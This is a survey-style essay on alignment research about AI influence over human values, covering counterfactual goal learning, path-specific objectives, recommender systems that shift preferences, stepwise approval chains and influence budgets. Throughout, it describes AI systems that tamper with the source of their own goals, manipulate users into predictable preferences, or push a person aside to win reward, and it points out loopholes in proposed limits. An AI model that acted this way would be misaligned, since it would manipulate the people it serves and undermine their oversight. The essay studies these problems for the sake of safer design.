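*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to make that event more or less likely. Armstrong and colleagues later applied similar thinking to agents that learn their goals, and explained it using an envelope.

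Suppose an agent's goal is written on a note in an envelope. If the goal is whatever somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can put in a note with an easy goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put in a note, but it learns nothing from that note about what would otherwise have been there.

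The general method, counterfactual learning, works for any process by which an agent learns a goal. Designers pick a default policy, which is a rule for how the agent might have behaved. In each possible world, the agent's goal is the one it would have learned by following that policy, however it actually behaves. The agent can investigate which world it is in, but its actions can't change the goal it has in that world.

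Armstrong and colleagues tried this on the example of the child choosing between banking and medicine. The default policy was for the child to walk straight to the mother, so the child's goal became whichever career she would have named.

- When the mother was certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9, against 9.5 for the ordinary agent.
- When both parents would have said "doctor", the counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9, against −0.1 for the ordinary agent.
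- When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, against 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

The mother's answer counts as correct in all three cases only because the default policy leads to her. If it had led to the father, his answer would have been the standard. The experiment therefore shows that the method follows the default, but not whether the default was a good choice. Doing nothing wouldn't have worked as a default here, because a child who never asks stays split evenly between banker and doctor. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that designers have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

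### A feed that chooses at random

The child's world has twelve squares and four possible pairs of answers, so it is easy to work out what would have happened. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tackled a more realistic problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A company has records of what its system showed people and what they picked. Before releasing a new system, it wants to know how that system would change their preferences.

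Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assumed a rule that links preferences to choices. They then trained a model to guess each user's preferences from past records, adjusting it until the guesses predicted what people picked. To forecast how preferences would drift under a new system, they let the system choose items for a simulated user, had the model guess the user's pick, added that pick to the record, and repeated.

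Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare the forecast with how people's preferences would develop if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. No such people exist to study, so the researchers instead used a recommender that picks items at random.

They then trained a recommender on the sum of three scores for the items users picked, based on the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the random feed. All the users were simulated. A system trained only for long-term engagement drove them towards a set of preferences that made them more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged.

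| Whose preferences score the items | System trained for engagement | System trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Users as they became | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users as they started | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Users as a random feed would have left them | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The loss of engagement is nearly 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. The higher sum is expected, since the second system was trained to raise it. In a more useful test, they trained both kinds of system against the learned model, without access to the simulated users. The system trained on all three scores still reached 15.52, while the one trained for engagement reached only 3.36. The learned model's estimates ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the engagement system was 7.17, which made that system look much safer than it was.

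The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they say real users would probably change in more complicated ways. They also use "preference" to mean only whatever drives a person's next click, which is very different from an idealized value.

A random feed isn't the same as no feed, either, because someone who gets random videos still spends the evening watching them. The equivalent for the region would be a planner that chose buildings at random.

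### Cutting the arrows

Farquhar and colleagues change how the AI calculates its score. A diagram of the situation would have four boxes: the AI's action, the region, the residents' minds, and the AI's score. Arrows run from the action to the region and to the minds, because the AI can build things and talk to people. Another arrow runs from the region to the minds, because people get used to where they live. Arrows also run from the region and the minds to the score.

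The action can therefore affect the score through the region alone, or by a route that passes through people's minds. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. Because minds are delicate, Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows into the minds box and fill it with the minds people would have had under a default action. The result is called a path-specific objective. The cut changes only the calculation, so the action can still change people's minds in the real region.

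*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that designers can always make an agent indifferent to something by editing the model it plans with, and gives deleting the score as the extreme case, which leaves the agent indifferent to everything and useless. The hard part is keeping the agent useful. An AI that ignored minds altogether wouldn't know that residents dislike noise, so its planning model has to include something about people's minds.

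Farquhar and colleagues suggest predicting how minds would develop if the AI followed some trustworthy default policy. Where that is too difficult, designers could use a rule of thumb about how minds usually change, or assume that minds stay as they are. Assuming no change comes close to using values from a fixed date, and a default policy of never interfering comes close to using V_N. The two remedies are thus the same calculation with different assumptions about how minds develop.

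It also matters when the default begins. In one of their tests, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. The researchers then gave this agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it pushed the person in by accident, and then it took the short path because the person was no longer in the way.

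Farquhar and colleagues think this is often the right behaviour, but it means the calculation starts afresh at every decision, from the world as it then is. Suppose the AI builds a railway because the residents would have wanted one anyway, and ten years of easy trips to town leave them scoring City at 6 and Wild at 5. If the default starts afresh, the AI now uses these scores and will probably build City. If the default goes back to the day the AI was switched on, it still uses the original scores of 3 for City and 6 for Wild, and leaves the region wild. Starting afresh keeps the AI working from the values of the people it serves, but each accidental influence becomes part of its next target. The original default excludes that influence, but the people in the calculation grow less like the actual residents every year.

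### Influence without an incentive

Removing the AI's reason to change people does not stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with simulated readers who become more interested in whatever topics a system shows them. All three ways of filling the box slowed the drift in readers' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. But the preferences still drifted, even when the system picked articles at random.

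Readers changed faster when they saw the same topic more often, and a system that guesses well shows people the same topics more often. So readers changed partly because the system was accurate. A rival method, which kept moving each system to a different population, slowed this drift at first because it also slowed learning. Later it made the systems more accurate, and the drift increased.

The same thing happens in the region. The AI leaves it wild because people without an AI would have preferred Wild to City by 6 to 3, and it gains nothing from how anyone changes afterwards. But the residents now live beside a well-kept forest with no bad road, and they come to score Wild at 9. In this case, the influence makes them happier with the plan. The restless people described earlier would instead come to prefer City by 8 to 3 after years in Wild, and the AI would still keep them there because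 people who had lived with the bad road would have preferred Wild.

Designers could forbid any plan that makes people's values develop differently than they would have without the AI. This is the constrained version among the eight objectives in Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, and it often allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to have teaching assistants and therapy chatbots.

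### What people would have done to themselves

The proposal treats change without the AI as trustworthy, or at least as nobody's fault. Arbital gives a reason to doubt this. If an AI did nothing for a thousand years, people might try to modify their own brains and accidentally leave themselves in a state of permanent bliss. E can correct false beliefs, but it would have little to correct if the modified people understood their condition perfectly and wanted nothing else. V_N would then favour bliss for everyone, and an AI that had prevented the accident would have to put people in that state itself.

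People can also do this to each other. Suppose that, without the AI, a paving company would have spent twenty years teaching the residents to love asphalt. The AI stops the company in its first week, and nobody in the region ever comes to like asphalt. V_N still scores Car Park at 8, because the residents would have loved asphalt without the AI, so an AI following V_N would pave the region.

The designers could count only the changes in values that people went through freely or for good reasons. Arbital calls for something like this, a general description of which changes count as progress. But the designers would then need a standard for judging changes whatever their cause, and a change would no longer be acceptable just because it happened without the AI.

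### Values that fit another life

People's values also suit the lives they lead. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) proposes a framework in which preferences depend on what people do, what they can do, and the surroundings in which they choose. For example, people tend to like activities they find easy. A powerful AI would change all three of these factors, so V_N describes people adapted to conditions that no longer exist.

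Suppose the river used to flood every spring and the AI built a barrier in its first year. Without the barrier, the residents would have wanted houses on high ground. They would also have come to admire people who turn out at night with sandbags, and to look down on anyone who relies on outside help. They would learn from E that the floods have stopped, and would presumably lose interest in high ground, but they might still admire self-reliance for its own sake. In that case, the AI would refuse to help the actual residents, who have never seen a flood and want help.

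The more the AI improves people's lives, the bigger this mismatch becomes. If it cures most diseases and ends poverty, V_N reflects the values people would have had if they had spent their lives ill and poor. Some of what people learn from hardship may be worth keeping, but nobody would choose to live through it just so that an AI could use the values they ended up with.

Fixed starting values have a similar fault, since the original residents also lived with floods. But those residents could say what they thought, whereas the people who would have held V_N are hypothetical, so nobody can ask them.

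### One history or many

There may also be no single answer to what people would have valued. An AI could probably forecast most people's views a few weeks ahead quite well, but their views fifty years ahead depend on who happens to move to the region, which books become popular and who wins close elections.

In their 2024 formula, Carroll and colleagues handle this by averaging. They weight each set of preferences a person might have had by its chance of arising without the AI. The scores of 3 and 6 could be an average of this kind:

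| What would have happened without the AI | Chance | Score for City | Score for Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-loved nature writer settles in the region | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| A factory opens there | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| Average | | 3 | 6 |

The average favours Wild, although people in one of the two possible histories would have preferred City. No population in either history has the average values. Averaging also requires a common scale for the scores, because multiplying both scores in the factory row by five would make City win by 13 to 12.

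As the decades pass, the number of possible histories grows, and the averages for many plans may be close together. The AI's choice would then depend on small errors in its guesses about people who never lived. Better forecasting might not help, because there may be no fact about how a chance event would have turned out in a world that never happened. Critics already raise this doubt about QACI, which uses only one imaginary day at a time.

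After a generation, the AI's actions also change who exists. A couple who meet on the AI's railway have children who would not otherwise exist, and the people they would otherwise have married have different children too. V_N would include the values of people who were never born and leave out those of the children born in their place. Designers could avoid this by counting only people alive at the start, but those people will all die eventually.

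One way to check the forecasts would be to keep a few regions free of the AI and see how values develop there. But their residents would still trade and talk with everybody else, so these regions wouldn't show what a world without the AI is like. And if the AI could cure cancer, it would be hard to justify withholding it from those residents for the sake of a comparison.

### Which AI is missing?

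"Without the AI" could mean that nobody builds this system, that somebody builds it and it does nothing, or that there are no AI systems at all. These cases used to be similar but no longer are, because if one company hadn't built its AI, another company's AI might well have done the same work.

Suppose two companies each run an AI that steers the region towards City, and either AI could turn the residents into City people by itself. If either AI had never existed, the other would have had the same effect. Compared with a world without it, neither AI has influenced anybody, so each may use City people's values as its no-AI baseline even though together they have changed everyone.

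Taking all AI systems away at once would solve this case. But the forecast would then have to start from some date before AI became common, and the imagined world would differ from the real one in millions of ways. The evidence is also poor. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives estimates of how AI affects people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. Its main comparison is between an AI that seeks a relationship with the user and one that avoids it. This is a good way to measure the effect of a design choice, but it can't show what either group would have wanted with no AI in their lives.

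*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations contaminate the data used to train later systems. A model trained on such records of past behaviour to predict how people "naturally" change would partly learn how they change when they use recommender systems.

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues still find the idea of an inactive AI useful for theory, and they advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. In some settings, designers could use a comparison they can observe, which is much more practical than imagining a world without AI. For example, they could compare a teaching system's effect on pupils with a human tutor's. But a tutor is a sensible comparison only because most people already accept the ways good tutors change their pupils.

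## Can the AI follow values that change by steps people accept?

Most people would object to a tutor who used hypnosis, even if the pupils ended up with the same opinions that good teaching would have given them. Perhaps an AI should therefore judge a change in people's values by how it comes about. One way is for people to approve each change before it happens. The AI serves their present idealized values, they agree to a small change in themselves, and the AI then serves the values they have afterwards.

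A comment on Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* suggests reflecting this way. The commenter is apparently Christiano, since he links to an earlier post of his own that matches one Christiano wrote in 2012. He doesn't want to settle for just any idealized self that approves of itself, and hopes to avoid that by "taking little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". For example, someone might start with a good night's sleep, then use their rested judgement to choose what to read.

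The commenter thinks this works best when people are too busy competing or fending off catastrophe to think well, because they can trust a version of themselves without those pressures. He expects it to lose its usefulness once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, because they then face hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. Even the simple early steps may favour some of a person's desires over others.

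Stepwise approval differs from the endorsement test because people must agree before the change. Car Park passed the endorsement test because its residents were glad afterwards, but here the AI needs approval from the original residents, who score Car Park at 0. Yudkowsky has a similar rule for everyday life, where a helpful person shouldn't go beyond what their friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer.

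Let V_t be people's idealized values at stage *t*. The AI uses V_t to choose the next change, and that choice can't affect V_t, so each decision has a fixed standard. But the choice does affect V_(t+1), which is the standard for the following step. An AI that plans two steps ahead can therefore choose the first step to influence how the second is evaluated.

If the steps happen only in imagined reflection, starting from people's minds at a fixed date, the AI's actions can't affect them. But even imagined steps can lead to values that people would have rejected at the start.

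### Ten small steps

Suppose a scale runs from 0, where people want to decide everything about their region themselves, to 1, where they want the AI to decide everything. People accept any change that moves them by up to 0.1. Ten accepted steps then take them from 0 to 1 without anyone lying to them, although at the start they would have refused to go even to 0.2. With a limit of 0.01, they can still reach 1, but it takes a hundred steps.

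Values can drift like this without an AI, but an AI can make the drift much faster. If each step of 0.1 were equally likely to go either way, ten steps would typically leave people about 0.3 from where they started (0.1 times the square root of ten). An AI that always proposes steps in the same direction would move them the full 1.0.

The steps must also last. If half of the accumulated change faded before each new step, people would never get beyond 0.2. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the effect of a single conversation faded within a month, so occasional conversations might not change people much. Where people live and whom they know affect them every day, so changes from these sources have less chance to fade.

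An outcome that people would once have refused isn't necessarily bad. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most would recoil from interracial marriage. Attitudes changed over many generations, and most of their descendants consider the change progress. Stepwise approval can't distinguish this from the slide towards letting the AI decide everything, because in both cases the people at each stage could have accepted the next.

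### A veto for the first people

One repair is to let the people at 0 veto any later stage. If they veto everything more than 0.1 away, the chain stops after one step. The veto is useful only if they will tolerate changes in later people that they wouldn't accept for themselves. If they would tolerate anything up to 0.5, the chain can run for five steps, but the AI can't take anyone to 1.

A veto like this would protect people from the worst kinds of drift, but it would also stop some improvements. Yudkowsky thinks something about the far future is certain to horrify people alive today, however well things go. The first people would have to judge whether their horror was a good reason to stop.

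The first people might not understand what they were judging. Carlsmith imagines an idealized version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world of complicated light patterns bouncing off tiny machines, and can explain only that it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. If the first people veto whatever they can't understand, their descendants can never go beyond that understanding, but if they allow it, the veto no longer protects anyone.

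Carlsmith also describes a civilization of imaginary ghosts who explore and think on his behalf. He would readily defer to them early on, but he becomes less confident as they grow stranger, though he can't point to a moment when they go wrong. This suggests a veto that gets stronger with distance from the starting point. Yudkowsky grades distance by whether a person would readily agree with a result, would need long education to see it, or would find it incomprehensible. But most of the change from 0 to 1 could be easy to understand. The people at 0 don't want an AI to decide everything, even though they know exactly what that means.

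A veto on every step would also give the first people a lot of control. Yudkowsky would let the programmers of an AI switch it off but not steer it. If they dislike the result, he would allow about three attempts, which gives them roughly 1.6 bits of influence over the future. People with a veto on each of ten steps would give ten yes-or-no answers, which could in principle pick one course out of 1,024.

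### Approval before and after

Another repair is to require people's approval both before and after each step, which would catch some mistakes. The restless people described earlier would agree to move from City to Wild, but once used to Wild they would prefer City, so the move doesn't meet the requirement. They therefore stay in City, even though they would rather be in Wild.

Requiring people's approval both before and after each step doesn't stop the drift from 0 to 1. The people at 0.4 accept a move to 0.5, and once at 0.5 they are content with the move because they are only 0.1 from where they were. If each step instead needs approval from every earlier stage, the people at 0 refuse to go to 0.2 and the chain stops, as it did with their strict veto.

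People can even approve of every change, both before and after it happens, and end up back where they started. In the earlier example with Farm, they welcome the moves from City to Farm, from Farm to Wild and from Wild back to City, and they are still glad of each one afterwards. An AI that decides when to stop proposing moves can therefore give the region any of the three plans, with full approval at every step.

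### Who chooses the order?

The order of the steps matters even when they don't form a circle. Suppose the residents are willing to spend a year either living in the forest or working in a theatre, but either year would make them lose interest in the other. By choosing which to propose first, the AI determines whether they become forest people or theatre people, even though they agree to every step.

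Designers could stop the AI from choosing the order of the steps. They could pick the order themselves, but then their choice would determine what kind of people the region ends up with. They could draw the steps at random, which would prevent anyone from steering the result but leave it to chance. Or they could let the residents choose, which seems best, provided the AI doesn't write the list they choose from. This would at least slow the drift, because people who choose for themselves are less likely to take ten steps in the same direction. But it applies only to changes that somebody proposes. Building a railway also changes people, and an AI that builds one has to do so before or after its other projects, so the order of its work still affects how people change.

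In a group, the steps can also change who gets to approve later steps. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay notes that early steps of idealization can shift the balance of power. Suppose 100 residents agree by a 60% majority that only people who attend weekly planning meetings should vote, and the 40 who objected don't attend. The remaining 60 pass another restriction by the same majority, which again excludes those who objected, and the 36 left do the same. About 22 people then decide for everyone, though about 60% of eligible voters supported each step.

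Yudkowsky accepts that this problem is a real possibility for CEV. If 80% of humanity wanted one thing and 20% another, he writes, the 80% might vote to exclude the others or to make sure that they grew up equally selfish. He declines to prohibit this in advance because he might prohibit something good by mistake. Requiring everyone's agreement would protect the 20%, but would also let any one person block any step.

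### Which kinds of influence do people accept?

So far, acceptance has depended on how far each step moves people. People also care how a change happens. Many would welcome a change that came from reading a good book but not the same change if it came from a hidden campaign.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preferences about what to prefer from preferences about how one's preferences form. Someone who has racist instincts and wishes they didn't has the first kind. Someone who objects to subliminal advertising, whatever the advertisement is for, has the second. The second kind matters because people can end up with preferences they approve of through a process they object to.

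The paper collects several attempts to say which routes are acceptable:

- A 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act would have banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways.
- Colburn argues that hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. This rules out manipulation and deliberately caused addiction, but allows learning and working on one's own character.
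- Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice.
- Thaler and Sunstein defend guidance that helps people reach their own goals and leaves those goals alone.

Colburn's test would exclude Car Park if the AI secretly arranged for the residents to have likeable neighbours who favour paving. If the AI published the plan and people moved in anyway, they would understand why they had come to favour paving, and the test would allow it. The ten steps from 0 to 1 could also be taken openly, so the test could allow them too. A rule that the AI must leave people's goals alone would exclude both, but it would also exclude most of what happens to people in City or Wild.

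Franklin and colleagues also argue that the usual conditions for idealizing someone, such as full information, calm and plenty of time, are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that what they really want emerges in the emotional parts of their lives. An AI that always consulted their calmest selves would impose a view of reflection they might not share. Such higher-level preferences shouldn't always win, either. A weak wish to be less fond of sweets, for example, shouldn't automatically override a strong love of them.

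People's views about which influence is acceptable can also change by steps. An AI might first persuade the residents that charming neighbours are a good source of opinions, and then supply the neighbours. To prevent this, designers could fix the rules about influence at the start and let only people's other values change. Franklin and colleagues don't propose or test such a procedure, but they call for research into how preferences change, and for ethical and legal standards for changing them.

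### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran express some of these ideas mathematically. To limit the AI's influence, they have designers choose a baseline, which might be very little intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The designers then measure the gap between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those expected under the baseline. The AI must keep this gap below a cap at every moment and keep the sum of the gaps over time within a budget.

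Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but their formula limits how far they may change, because the gap it measures includes the effects of all earlier steps. If people would have stayed at 0 under the baseline and the cap is 0.1, the AI can take the first of the ten steps towards 1 but not the second. The formula therefore stops the drift even without the budget. If the cap applied only to the newest shift, all ten steps would stay within it, and only the budget could stop them.

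Adding up gaps also has the odd result that a person who changes once by 0.1 and stays that way uses another 0.1 of the budget at every later moment. A budget of 2 runs out after twenty moments, even though the person has not changed since the first.

The protection has a more serious gap because the formula compares expected preferences, which are averages. Suppose somebody's preference would have stayed at 0.5, and the AI is equally likely to push it to 0 or to 1. The expected preference is still 0.5, so the formula measures no influence. Designers could correct this by comparing the whole range of possible results.

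Another limit forbids an AI from acting in ways that are expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This would stop it from promoting Car Park with false claims about asphalt, but the AI in that example never makes any. Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave moral disagreement out of this limit.

They report no experiments, and they leave others to choose the sizes of the cap and the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline. Nobody can test the limits until someone makes those choices. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people are already on course for addiction, discrimination or violence. A small budget would then prevent the AI from helping them. They suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence, which would put the strictest limits on an AI that plans a whole region.

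### Leaving options open

An AI that doesn't know which steps people will accept could avoid committing them to any. Yudkowsky wants CEV to "leave options open, waiting for our decision" where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made. He designed CEV to start by combining everyone's volition for a similar reason, because a collective procedure can later let each person's own volition govern their life. He thinks a procedure that began with separate individuals could never become a collective one.

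Kanwal and Tran similarly want an AI to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want. In the region, that seems to favour Wild, since a forest is much quicker to clear than to grow back. But after long enough in Wild, the residents could still build City but would no longer want to.

Researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly someone's actions affect what happens next, and by that measure the residents have lost nothing. Kanwal and Tran point out that this isn't enough, because an AI can also narrow what people are able to believe or want. To keep City open in this fuller sense, the AI would have to make sure that people in Wild still visited cities and heard from people who love cities, and doing so would also influence them.

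Yudkowsky expects the waiting to end eventually, and thinks direct votes could take over once people are wise enough that their decisions match their volition. This match is a good reason to hand over power only if it comes from better judgement, because decisions can also match volition when people have come to want very little. The residents trained under Contentment, for example, want whatever they have, so their decisions would match their volition immediately.

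### Is doing nothing neutral?

Leaving options open would be safest if the AI could wait without affecting anybody's values. In the region, waiting turns the residents into Wild people. The original residents would reject this, since they prefer City. If the AI needs approval for everything that changes people, it also needs approval to wait, which it won't get.

Designers could exempt inaction from the rule. Suppose half the residents would veto City and the other half would veto Wild. With the exemption, the region stays wild, and the residents who wanted Wild get their way without persuading the others. The region would also stay wild without the exemption, even though the AI would have no permitted option. ParetoUD gave inaction the same advantage.

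Yudkowsky recognises that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Kanwal and Tran similarly conclude from research on tools and media that no system through which people interact is neutral. A coin toss between City and Wild would be impartial, but either plan would still change the residents.

Calling an option neutral requires saying what people's values would otherwise have been, and any answer is open to dispute. But options that aren't neutral can still differ greatly. Building ten houses changes people less than building a city, and is easier to undo. An AI can prefer smaller, more reversible changes while acknowledging that all of them have some effect. Its designers would still need to decide how much delay is acceptable, because people who need homes now go without them while the AI waits.

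### What someone has to decide beforehand

Stepwise approval and a fixed date both leave important decisions to whoever sets up the AI.

| Decision | Values from a fixed date | Values that change by accepted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Everyone in the extrapolation base on that date | Everyone at the start, plus a rule for admitting people born later |
| When to read people's minds | Once, on the chosen date | Repeatedly, at chosen intervals |
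| How to idealize people | All of E, for every question the AI may ever face | Enough of E to judge whether people would accept the next step on reflection |
| How much change to allow | Whatever the original people would want | The size of a step, the total distance and any veto |
| Who proposes changes | Nobody needs to | The residents, the AI, the designers or chance |
| What happens if people refuse | The AI follows the starting values anyway | A default, which also changes people |

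A fixed date requires fewer decisions but relies much more on the idealization procedure. If the procedure gets people's values wrong, nobody later has the authority to correct it. Under stepwise approval, people can notice a mistake and refuse to go further, so not every question has to be settled by E in advance. But the mistake may also have changed the people themselves, in which case they may not notice it.

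Someone must also decide whether people can change the rules that limit each step. If they can, the AI could propose raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2, then to 0.3, and the protection would gradually weaken as values change. If they can't, the rules are fixed much like values from a fixed date, but they fix only how people may change, not what people should want.

Fixing only the rules leaves fewer things to get wrong, but Yudkowsky doubts he could do even that. He says that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, at least three would be wrong. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition will write a bill of rights for the procedure that replaces CEV, and perhaps make it binding forever. The fixed date would then be the day the AI works out that bill of rights. If the AI has already started to act by then, it will have influenced the people whose volition it extrapolates.
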